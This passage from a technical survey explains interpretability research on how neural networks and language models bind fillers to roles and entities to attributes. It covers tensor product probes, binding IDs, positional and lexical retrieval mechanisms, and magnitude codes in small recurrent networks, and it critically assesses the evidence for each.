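With 64 role dimensions, every square can have its own slot, so the probe only rewrites the 192 separate directions. With 52 role dimensions and two filler dimensions, it can't give every square its own slot, but it still reached 99%, matching the separate probes while using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Two filler dimensions are enough for three states because only the differences between the three scores affect the choice.

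A score of 99% has to be compared with what a linear probe could score from the moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* reported that linear probes beat chance even on an untrained OthelloGPT. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that a linear probe told only where discs were placed, and not which were flipped, would get about 80% of squares right with these labels. OthelloGPT's vectors must therefore also contain the results of flips.

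Accuracy is weaker evidence that OthelloGPT shares components across squares. Lee and colleagues built an artificial encoding that gives each combination of square and state its own random vector and adds the vectors up, much like McCoy and colleagues' random encoder. A tensor product probe also reached 99% accuracy on this encoding, which has no shared components.

They also compared their probe with a truncated singular value decomposition, a general method for compressing the 192 directions. With about as many adjustable values as the probe, the compressed directions reached only 85%, and they needed about 50% more values to reach 99%. This comparison favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained for accuracy, while the decomposition only approximated existing directions. A low-rank probe trained from the start would be a fairer comparison.

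The learned square vectors are better evidence. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belong to neighbouring squares on the board. The row and column gaps between squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random encoding and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random colours. Some of the pattern therefore comes from which positions occur in real games, but OthelloGPT adds a good deal to it. An untrained OthelloGPT would be another useful baseline, since *Emergent World Representations* found a jumbled version of the board's grid in its probes of such a model.

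Lee and colleagues also used the probe to change one square's state inside OthelloGPT and checked whether the predicted legal moves changed accordingly. Errors were close to zero, even after several changes at once. But edits based on ordinary linear probes did equally well, and the researchers tried many edit strengths for each test position, so the result doesn't favour the factorised form. They don't claim that OthelloGPT natively represents the board as a TPR. They do show that the 192 directions are related in a way that separate probes don't reveal.

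### The hyperdimensional probe

Another approach is to fix the symbolic code in advance and train a network to translate a language model's vectors into it. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) does this with a vector symbolic architecture (VSA). It assigns each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1. Binding two vectors means multiplying their corresponding entries. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, multiplying the result by one of the vectors recovers the other.

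The training inputs were analogies with the last word missing, such as *Denmark : krone = Mexico :*. The target for this input is

$$y=\operatorname{sign}(v_{\text{Denmark}}\odot v_{\text{krone}}+v_{\text{Mexico}}\odot v_{\text{peso}}),$$

where $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product and sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. If the probe produces this code, multiplying it by the vector for *Mexico* gives a noisy version of the vector for *peso*. Each country in effect serves as the role of its currency.

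Bronzini and colleagues took the last token's vectors from the second half of a model's layers, merged them into one vector, and trained a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters to produce the code from it. They did this for six models, from GPT-2-medium to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. They then tested the probes on reworded prompts, such as *Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to*.

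The probes ranked the missing word first in 83% of cases on average. SAEs trained on the same vectors had it among their ten most active features in 46% of cases. Llama 4 Scout itself ranked the right word first only 8% of the time, often because it predicted a space instead. Bronzini and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state often contains an answer that the model does not output.

The control-task objection applies strongly here, because the reworded prompts contain the same pairs as the training prompts. A probe that detects *Mexico* and the subject of currencies could output *peso* because it memorised the pair during training. The researchers' null test shuffled the language model's vectors among the inputs, which lowered the similarity between predicted and correct codes from as much as 0.89 to about 0.5. That rules out a probe that ignores its input, but not one that uses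 the input to look up a memorised answer. A control task could pair each country with a random currency during training. If the probe recovered the random currencies equally well, its success with the real ones would be little evidence that the language model knows them.

The scoring also favors the probe, because Bronzini and colleagues tried unbinding with several concepts from the prompt, then selected the best by comparing the results with the prompt's concepts and the correct answer. Even so, in Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, the probe found no concepts for about 90% of arithmetic analogies, compared with 1% to 2% of grammatical ones. Either these models don't represent the answers to arithmetic prompts or the probe didn't learn to extract numbers.

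In a second experiment, Bronzini and colleagues studied wrong answers in reading comprehension. They trained new probes to recover the main concepts of a question, then applied them before and after Llama 3.1-8B answered each of 10,000 questions. The model included the correct answer in 68% of its responses. The extracted concepts' similarity to the question fell by 4.8% overall after the model answered, and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. In the wrong cases, their similarity to the correct answer rose slightly. The researchers suggest that Llama's errors may come from losing track of the question rather than from lacking the relevant knowledge.

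In one example, the question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. The correct answer was solar energy and water, but Llama answered "water and heat". The probe found *hydrogen* before the answer but not after it. GPT-2-medium showed no such difference between its wrong answers and the full sample, so its errors may have another cause.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The share of question concepts after the answer correlated at only 0.2 with the quality of the answer. The cause could also run the other way. The later vector reflects the words Llama has just written, so a wrong answer may itself move the vector away from the question. The target codes in this experiment add up concepts without binding them, so the probe recovers a bag of words and provides no evidence about structure.

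### Analogies and autoencoders from the same formula

The formula behind constituent edits also explains the vector analogies in word embeddings. If the sentences within each of two pairs differ only in whether the subject is *doctor* or *lawyer*, a TPR predicts the same vector difference for both pairs. One can therefore take the difference from one pair, or calculate it from the TPR, and use it to predict the vector of a missing sentence in the other.

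Zhang and McCoy tested 44,468 analogies of this kind, as well as analogies between number sequences. They counted an analogy as solved when the correct item's vector was the closest of all the candidates. Differences calculated from the TPR matched or outperformed differences between the networks' own vectors. One likely reason is that the standard method combines three network vectors, each of which departs from the formula, while the TPR method uses only one. Most of these analogies keep the roles fixed and change a filler, so a lookup table of pairs would also solve them.

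The SAEs that Zhang and McCoy built from fitted TPRs also rely on unbinding. The feature for *actor* as subject unbinds the subject and compares the result with the vector for *actor*. Its strength is the resulting score, or zero if the score is negative. They compared these SAEs with two trained kinds. A top-k SAE discovers features by itself and keeps only the most active ones, while a supervised SAE learns with labels that assign each feature to a word-role pair. Feature quality is the probability that a feature is more active in a sentence that contains its pair than in one that doesn't. These are the averages over three models of each type:

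| SAE | $R^2$, embedding models | $R^2$, language models | Quality, embedding models | Quality, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.983 | 0.982 | 82.0% | 95.3% |
| Supervised | 0.973 | 0.993 | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Built from TPR | 0.938 | 0.987 | 99.8% | 98.1% |

The constructed SAEs average 0.96 in reconstruction across all six models, slightly below the trained ones. Their features correspond to word-role pairs more reliably than those of the top-k SAEs, which were trained without labels. The supervised SAEs are a fairer comparison, and the constructed SAEs are about equal to them in quality.

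Reconstruction is a poor measure of whether the vectors are TPRs. The TPR itself fits the embedding models much better than the language models, yet the constructed SAEs reconstruct the language models better. Zhang and McCoy also don't report how many features are active at once in the constructed SAEs. An SAE is useful largely because few of its features are active for any one input, but a constructed feature for *actor* may also respond to *director* if the two filler vectors are similar.

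### What an autoencoder misses about bound pairs

If a network builds word-role pairs from shared parts, an SAE that finds every pair still misses that shared structure. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) surveyed relational composition, the question of how networks combine features into larger structures. Lee and colleagues write that SAEs typically treat concepts as "a bag of linear directions".

The similarity between two bound pairs shows what is lost. For a plain TPR,

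$$(f\otimes r)\cdot(f'\otimes r')=(f\cdot f')(r\cdot r').$$

If the vectors for subject and object are perpendicular, their dot product is 0, so cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have no similarity. Cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject do have some, because *cats* = (2, 1) and *dogs* = (0, 3) have a dot product of 3. An analyst who grouped SAE features by similarity would put cats-as-subject with dogs-as-subject and miss that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object involve the same animal.

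The missing relationship matters for rare combinations because an SAE needs a feature for every filler-role pair, and it may never learn one for a pair that hardly occurs in its training text. A TPR can calculate that pair's representation from its filler and role, provided the network combines them systematically. The missing relationship also matters for monitoring, because an analyst who finds the feature for a person as the sender of a payment would have to search again for the same person as the recipient.

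The relationship can sometimes be recovered. In a TPR, the similarities among the subject features match those among the object features, up to a constant factor. An analyst could match features across the two sets by comparing these patterns of similarity, but would first have to sort the features by role.

### Looking for parts without a role hypothesis

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a tensor product probe requires the analyst to know in advance what structure to look for, and the constructed probes and SAEs have the same limitation. Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn presented an unsupervised method at ICLR 2026 that avoids it. Their method divides the representation space into subspaces, which are sets of directions that belong together, without labels for what each should contain.

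A TPR gives one reason to expect such subspaces. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the first column of the matrix contains only the subject's filler and the second only the object's. Each role still has its own subspace after the linear transformation, as long as $W$ keeps them apart. A method that found these subspaces would show that the network has two slots, even if nobody had thought to look for subject and object.

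An analyst would still have to work out what each slot means and whether the slots share fillers, because *cats* could have unrelated vectors in the two subspaces. To test for shared fillers, the analyst could fit a linear map from one subspace to the other on some of the words, then check whether it works for the rest. This is another form of the withheld-pair test.

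## How language models link entities to their attributes

A role-filler formula describes a finished vector, but it doesn't explain how a model answers a question. Suppose a prompt reads *Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?* The pairing of Bob with Rome appears only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training. It has to link *Bob* to *Rome* as it processes the text, then use that link to answer the question.

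The model has a separate vector for each name and each city, rather than storing the whole sentence at its full stop, so it only needs a way to link the vectors that belong together.

### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models use matching tags, which they call binding IDs. The model adds a tag to the vector for *Alice* and a matching tag to the vector for *Paris*, then does the same for *Bob* and *Rome* with a different pair of tags. To answer the question, it looks for the city whose tag matches Bob's. If $f_E(e)$ is the content of an entity, $f_A(a)$ is the content of an attribute and $k$ is the number of the pair, the two vectors are

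$$z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The tags $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can be different vectors, as long as later stages of the model treat them as a match.

Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with LLaMA-30b and prompts that, for example, placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They replaced the vectors for *France* at every layer with those for the first country in another prompt, and held the other vectors fixed. When asked about Alice, the model favoured the new country's capital, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. This fits the proposal, because the replacement vectors have different content but the same tag.

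Researchers have tested whether a model uses token position to match names to countries when a prompt describes two people and their countries. LLaMA models apply position information inside attention, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without altering the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely affected the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, shifting answers toward whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person the question was about.

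### Swapping the tags

A tag never appears without content, so nobody can read it off directly. Averaging over many prompts removes the content, however, because the same countries turn up in both positions. The difference between the two averages is then an estimate of the difference between the tags:

$$\Delta_A = \operatorname{mean}(z_A \text{ in pair 2}) - \operatorname{mean}(z_A \text{ in pair 1}) \approx b_A(2) - b_A(1).$$

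Feng and Steinhardt estimated this from 500 samples. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second country's should exchange their tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The same method exchanges the names' tags. These are the shares of answers that still matched the original text:

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
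|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same edits to both, with random directions | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the answers for the prompt's two countries, after correcting for any general preference for one of them, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy near zero therefore means the edit reversed the links rather than erasing them. The recovery after both swaps also shows that the edits didn't simply damage the vectors.

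The reversed links also affected further reasoning. A harder task for LLaMA-65b added facts such as *The person living in Paris likes tan* and asked for a person's favourite colour. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79 without an edit, between 0.24 and 0.28 after a single swap, and 0.71 and 0.77 after both swaps.

Valid tags seem to fill a continuous region, called the binding subspace, in which the model confuses tags that are close together. Using LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt gave two entity-attribute pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added various combinations of the estimated differences between tags. Accuracy recovered whenever the pairs' new tags were far enough apart, even for combinations the model had not produced itself. Random directions did not work as tags.

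The swaps also worked on most of the other tasks and became more reliable as the Pythia and LLaMA models grew larger. Tags also transferred between tasks. On prompts with three people and three countries, the task's own tags gave 0.88 accuracy, tags from prompts about people and foods gave 0.80, and tags from prompts about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Tags from biographies, where each attribute is a whole description, gave only 0.47, compared with 0.31 for random vectors. The model therefore seems to reuse much, but not all, of the same tagging system for different subjects.

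### Adding a tag or multiplying by a role

A tensor product representation multiplies content by a role, whereas a binding ID adds a tag to the content. Moving the same city from the first pair to the second therefore changes its vector differently in each case. Let *Paris* be (2, 1) and *Rome* be (0, 3). For addition, let the tags be (1, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second. For multiplication, let each role vector have a single entry, 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so binding only rescales the city's vector.

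| City and form | First pair | Second pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paris*, tag added | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| *Rome*, tag added | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| *Paris*, multiplied by role | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |
| *Rome*, multiplied by role | (0, 3) | (0, 6) | (0, 3) |

Addition changes both cities by the same amount, while the change from multiplication depends on the city. In the multiplication example, the average change is (1, 2), and adding it to *Paris* in the first pair gives (3, 3) instead of (4, 2). Feng and Steinhardt's swaps succeeded with one average difference for all countries, which is evidence for addition.

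It isn't conclusive, because the vectors for different countries probably have a lot in common. Write a country's vector as $m + d$, where $m$ is the average over all countries and $d$ is what distinguishes this one. In a TPR, moving the country from role $r_1$ to role $r_2$ changes its contribution by

$$(m+d)\otimes(r_2-r_1) = m\otimes(r_2-r_1) + d\otimes(r_2-r_1).$$

Averaging recovers exactly the first term, which is the same for every country. If later stages of the model rely mainly on this term, the swaps would work even though the model multiplies. To distinguish multiplication from pure addition, one could measure the change for each country and subtract the average change. If the model multiplies, each country should have its own characteristic remainder, which pure addition would not produce.

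Fitting a linearly transformed TPR can't decide the matter, because it can mimic an added tag exactly. If every filler vector and every role vector gets an extra entry of 1, their tensor product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} f\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r^\top & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} f r^\top & f\\ r^\top & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix contains $f$ and $r$ separately as well as their product. $W$ can discard the product and add the other two, which leaves content plus a tag. A good TPR fit to a single token's vector is therefore compatible with binding IDs.

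The difference becomes important when one vector has to hold several pairs. Adding up the tagged cities gives

$$(\text{Paris}+b_1)+(\text{Rome}+b_2) = (\text{Rome}+b_1)+(\text{Paris}+b_2),$$

so the total no longer shows which city had which tag. Binding IDs avoid this problem only because each city keeps its own token. If a model simply added tagged vectors together at the full stop, bag-of-words roles would fit sentences of the same length as well as any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues found that bidirectional roles fit much better, so models must combine content and position in some other way there.

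Models don't always use binding IDs, even for separate tokens. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model, a list of options such as *C: Negative* and *A: Positive*, followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the vectors at the end of each option word and the white space after it with vectors from a prompt in which the two labels were swapped. These tokens were the same in both prompts, yet replacing their vectors almost completely reversed the model's choice of label. A binding ID would also have been the same in both, so the vectors must have contained information about the label itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. As in role-filler binding, one vector holds both parts, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model adds or multiplies them.

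### Tags that follow the order of mention

Binding IDs seem to depend largely on the order in which the pairs appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used prompts that placed seven objects in lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with *Box Z contains the*. They collected the vectors for the box's letter in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the vectors lay along one direction in the order in which the boxes appeared in the prompt.

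Moving the vector for the first box along this direction changed the model's answer. In one prompt, one step changed the answer from *coffee* to *stone*, and two steps changed it to *map*. Three steps gave *map* again, and four skipped the next object and gave the one after it. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that tags vary continuously and nearby ones are hard to tell apart.

Dai and colleagues also checked that the direction doesn't just encode token position. They added phrases such as *I will find out that* to the start of the prompt, which moved every later token but left the order of the boxes unchanged. A box's place along the direction correlated strongly with its order and hardly at all with the length of the added phrase. This result explains how Feng and Steinhardt could change apparent token positions without disturbing the links. They changed the positions after the model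 had computed the vectors, so any information about order in the vectors remained.

However, the direction seems to record the order in which things are mentioned, whether or not the text links them. When Dai and colleagues rewrote their prompts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in *I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E*, the direction still tracked the order almost as well. They found similar directions in Llama-3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. They analysed only the tokens of the final phrase, so their results don't show how the model assigns an order to the original objects and boxes.

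### Longer lists need more than order

Order works well as a tag for two or three pairs but becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two tasks and two of the models on all ten. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an answer:

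- **Positional:** the model works out which group the question is about and retrieves the item at that place in the list.
- **Lexical:** the model searches for the item that belongs with the name in the question.
- **Reflexive:** the model follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

On an ordinary prompt, all three give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts:

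- *Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?*
- *Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

Researchers copied the last token's vector from the Ann question into the Tim question, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector specifies the second group, the model should answer *jam*. If it specifies the name *Ann*, the answer should be *ale*, and if it contains a pointer to *pie*, the answer should be *pie*. If the vector has no effect, the answer should remain *tea*.

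With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined almost all of Gemma-2-2b's answers for the first and last groups, but only about 20% of its answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the positional information were only approximate. This imprecision increased as the list got longer, which explains why studies of two or three pairs had found a purely positional mechanism.

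Of the other two mechanisms, the lexical one was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one when the answer came first. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the vector for *tea* can include *Tim*, but not the reverse. A lexical search therefore works for *What does Tim love?* but not for *Who loves tea?* To answer the second question, the model can use the reflexive mechanism: it copies a pointer from *Tim* to *tea* as it processes the list, picks the pointer up when *tea* appears in the question, and follows it back to *Tim*.

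Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed pointer to *pie* is just the answer *pie*. They copied the vector from a prompt whose answer was *cod* into a prompt that doesn't contain *cod*, and the model did not output *cod*. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output *cod*. The earlier vector must therefore contain something that the model still has to look up in the prompt.

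They combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve. Its width $\sigma$ and the lexical and reflexive weights all vary with position. On one task, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2b scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

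This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the extra mechanisms. The position-only prediction puts all its probability on one group, so it scores worse than the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the bell curve and removed only the lexical and reflexive terms, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The extra mechanisms clearly help, but much of the improvement comes from allowing position to be imprecise. The scores also compare averages over 150 edits for each combination of positions, so 0.95 doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

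Adding up to about 10,000 tokens of unrelated sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made positional information even less precise for the early groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Their results conflict with the simplest version of binding IDs, in which only an attribute's content and tag affect the answer. A lexical search for *Tim* works only if the vector for *tea* also contains information about *Tim*. Feng and Steinhardt may have missed this because they mostly used two or three pairs, where order alone is usually enough.

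### Pointers to earlier tokens

Retrieval can also take several steps. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. They mainly analyzed Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 examples that it answered correctly.

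One proposed mechanism for linking entities to their attributes is called a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two places. One copy is an address, stored at an earlier token next to information the model may need later. The other is a pointer, stored at a later token. Attention compares the two copies, and when they match, it copies the information stored next to the address to the later token.

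For these stories, the model uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry their order in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, each drink's token carries the order of its character and container, as well as its own.
3. The final token uses the order of the character and container in the question to find the order of the right drink, which it holds in layers 34 to 52.
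4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that order to retrieve the drink itself.

The best evidence for the separate steps comes from copying the final token's vector from one story to another. In the receiving story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was *coffee*. In the other story, the right answer was *tea*, the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered *tea*. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered *beer*, which was wrong in the receiving story and absent from the other. At those layers, the vector must have encoded that the answer was the first drink, but not which drink that was.

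However, the experiment used only two characters, so it can't show whether order would remain reliable in a longer story. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't. Prakash and colleagues also place the link at the drink's token, which combines information about the whole group, while Feng and Steinhardt describe matching tags on separate tokens. Prakash and colleagues' account agrees better with McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS's vectors fit best when each one includes earlier tokens.

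### Learning to link variables to values

A small network can learn such links from scratch. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as *b = 8*, *q = b* and *z = q*, and a final line asking for the value of one variable. Finding the value of *z* here takes three steps, and the programs required up to four. They also contained irrelevant assignments, so the network had to pick out the relevant chain.

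The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer was a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. It then learned to guess the number on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains often start on those lines. Later, it learned to follow the assignments and eventually got more than 99.9% of the test programs right.

The network kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it passed that number directly to the final token, and it followed the chain mainly when the shortcut would have failed. The larger models in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study also combine position with more exact methods.

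Wu and colleagues also identified 10 directions that predict a variable's value and 26 that predict its name within the vector that stores both. Swapping only the value directions between programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%. The name and value therefore occupy largely separate parts of the vector, as they would if the network added a tag to the content, whereas a pure product would mix them. The account is incomplete for the longest chains, four-step programs, because the researchers could not trace the value after the second step even though the network answered correctly.

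### How attention could build a role-filler sum

Attention provides a way to get from separate tagged tokens to a single vector with TPR structure. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head $h$ gives token $j$ a weight $\alpha_{h,j}$, multiplies the token's vector $x_j$ by a fixed matrix $M_h$, and adds up the results. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors between layers, the heads together add

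$$\sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\, M_h x_j = W\,\mathrm{vec}\!\left(\sum_j x_j \otimes \alpha_j\right), \qquad W = (M_1, M_2, \dots).$$

This is a linearly transformed TPR. The fillers are the token vectors, and each role vector $\alpha_j$ lists the weight each head gives to token $j$. For example, if one head gives the subject a weight of 0.9 and the object 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the role vectors are (0.9, 0.2) for the subject and (0.1, 0.8) for the object. These vectors are linearly independent, so the layer can put both nouns into one vector while preserving which is the subject and which is the object.

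Attention heads can represent roles consistently only if their attention weights depend on structure rather than on the particular words. If the heads gave *cats* and *dogs* different weights in the same position, the role would change with the word filling it. Added tags could prevent this by giving attention a signal that depends on a token's place, not its content. A model could then use the tags to find the right tokens and different heads to combine them. The algebra shows only that this is possible for one layer, and a trained model passes the result through many more.

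*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), by Smolensky and others, constructs transformers that process symbols. This shows that the architecture can do so, but training may lead to a different solution. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) interprets a trained model, GPT-2, in terms of binding and adding vectors. However, a resemblance between GPT-2 and a vector symbolic architecture doesn't by itself show that GPT-2's answers depend on those operations.

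## Where the decomposition fails or is not unique

A network can perform a task well even though its vectors don't match a TPR with any of the roles the analyst tried. The poor fit is easy to notice because substitution accuracy stays low under every role scheme, as it did for some of the 2018 networks with bidirectional decoders. Even when a TPR fits well, a different decomposition can fit equally well, and an analyst can find this out only by fitting that one too.

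### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. Each network reads the sequence and then writes it out, taking each token it writes as its next input. The researchers varied the size of the hidden state from 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the test sequences exactly, and those with at least 128 numbers repeated nearly all of them.

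The researchers expected each position to have its own subspace, but using a version of distributed alignment search, they found such subspaces only in networks of the two largest sizes. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked in some medium-sized networks but not in the smallest.

The gates, which control how much of each new input enters the vector, suggested another explanation. When the vector had 1,024 numbers, different gates shut abruptly at different positions, giving each position its own part of the vector. When it had only 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so every token entered the same space, each at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

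Their toy model of this code shrinks each token to 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Let A, B and C be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sequence B A B then becomes

$$1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}+0.4\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}+0.16\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\1.16\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The decoder works through it like this:

1. The largest entry belongs to B, so it writes B and subtracts B at scale 1, which leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0).
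2. The largest entry now belongs to A, so it writes A and subtracts A at scale 0.4, which leaves (0, 0.16, 0).
3. Only B remains, so it writes B.

Apart from rounding errors, this works for sequences of any length, because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on never adds up to more than 0.67, so the later tokens together can't outweigh the first.

However, a linear probe can't read the third token from this vector. Any linear score that rises when B is third rises 6.25 times as much when B is first, because B has a weight of 1 in first position and 0.16 in third. The decoder succeeds only because it removes the earlier tokens before reading the third.

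### Testing the magnitude code

To test this account in trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $e$ for each token and a set of scales $s_j$ for each position $j$. They then replaced one token by adding a scaled difference to the network's vector $h$:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+c .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ are learned vectors that let each entry of $h$ have its own scale. These are the shares of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence:

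| Edit | 48 numbers | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled token vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The test in the top row is harder than the others because its edits change about half the positions at once, while the other edits change only one token. That difference can't explain a score of 0.00 against 0.87, but it probably widens the gap in the medium-sized networks. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the edit couldn't learn how scale changes with position, accuracy with 64 numbers fell to 21%.

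Probes of the same 64-number networks give separate evidence. A linear probe that predicted the whole sequence at once scored 1%, and a nonlinear one scored 4%. A new GRU decoder scored 25% without its previous outputs as input and 98% with them. A probe designed to remove one token at a time scored 97%.

The feedback also affects what the network learns. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 64-number vectors and no feedback, the networks still solved the task, and linear probes of the vectors scored 89%. A magnitude code is therefore useful mainly to a small network that reads its memory in order. Thirty tokens and nine positions make 270 combinations, and a 64-number vector has only 64 perpendicular directions to hold them, whereas a magnitude code needs only 30.

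Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that such a code would not suit a network that needs to access positions in any order. They tested only GRUs, but suspect that large language models might still use something like it because those models also fit many features into a limited space.

### A magnitude code is still a TPR

The toy code fits the TPR formula exactly, even though it contradicts the view that every position has its own subspace. The fillers are the token vectors, and the roles are the one-dimensional vectors 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Exact unbinding fails because these roles are all multiples of one another. Constituent edits still work: subtracting 0.4 times A from the vector for B A B and adding 0.4 times C gives (0, 1.16, 0.4), which decodes to B C B.

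The edits to the trained networks have the same form, because elementwise multiplication is also a special case of a linearly transformed tensor product representation (TPR). A TPR with left-to-right roles should therefore, in principle, describe the smallest networks at least as well as the scaled token vectors do.

In practice, DISCOVER might still miss the later tokens, because it minimises squared error and their contributions are tiny. If every token is equally likely at every position in the toy code, the third token accounts for only about 2% of the variance. A fit that missed that token completely would have an $R^2$ of about 0.98. Measuring accuracy separately for each position would reveal the problem.

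### Zhang and McCoy's reply

Zhang and McCoy argue that TPRs can capture structures like the ones Csordás and colleagues found. They point out that linear probes can't fully recover the sequences stored in their own GRUs and LSTMs, although TPRs fitted to the same vectors reach nearly perfect substitution accuracy. The algebra supports their conclusion, but their networks differ from the ones that showed the clearest magnitude codes:

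| | Smallest-but-one GRU in Csordás and colleagues | GRU in Zhang and McCoy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the vector | 64 | 256 |
| Vocabulary | 30 | 20 |
| Sequence length | 1 to 9 | always 6 |
| Token-position pairs | 270 | 120 |
| Design | one network reads and writes | separate encoder and decoder |
| Tasks | repeat | copy, reverse |

The hidden states of Zhang and McCoy's GRUs have more than twice as many dimensions as there are token-position pairs, so the GRUs had much less need for a magnitude code. The linear probes were also much more accurate. For the reversing GRU, their accuracy ranged from 59% on the first number of the sequence to 100% on the last two.

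That range fits a graded magnitude code. The reversing decoder writes the last number first, and the probes get steadily worse for the numbers it writes later. The copying GRU's decoder starts with the first number, and the probes are perfect for that number and drop to about 95% for the last two. But the probes had little training, and features with a small scale take longer to learn, so longer training might remove some of the pattern.

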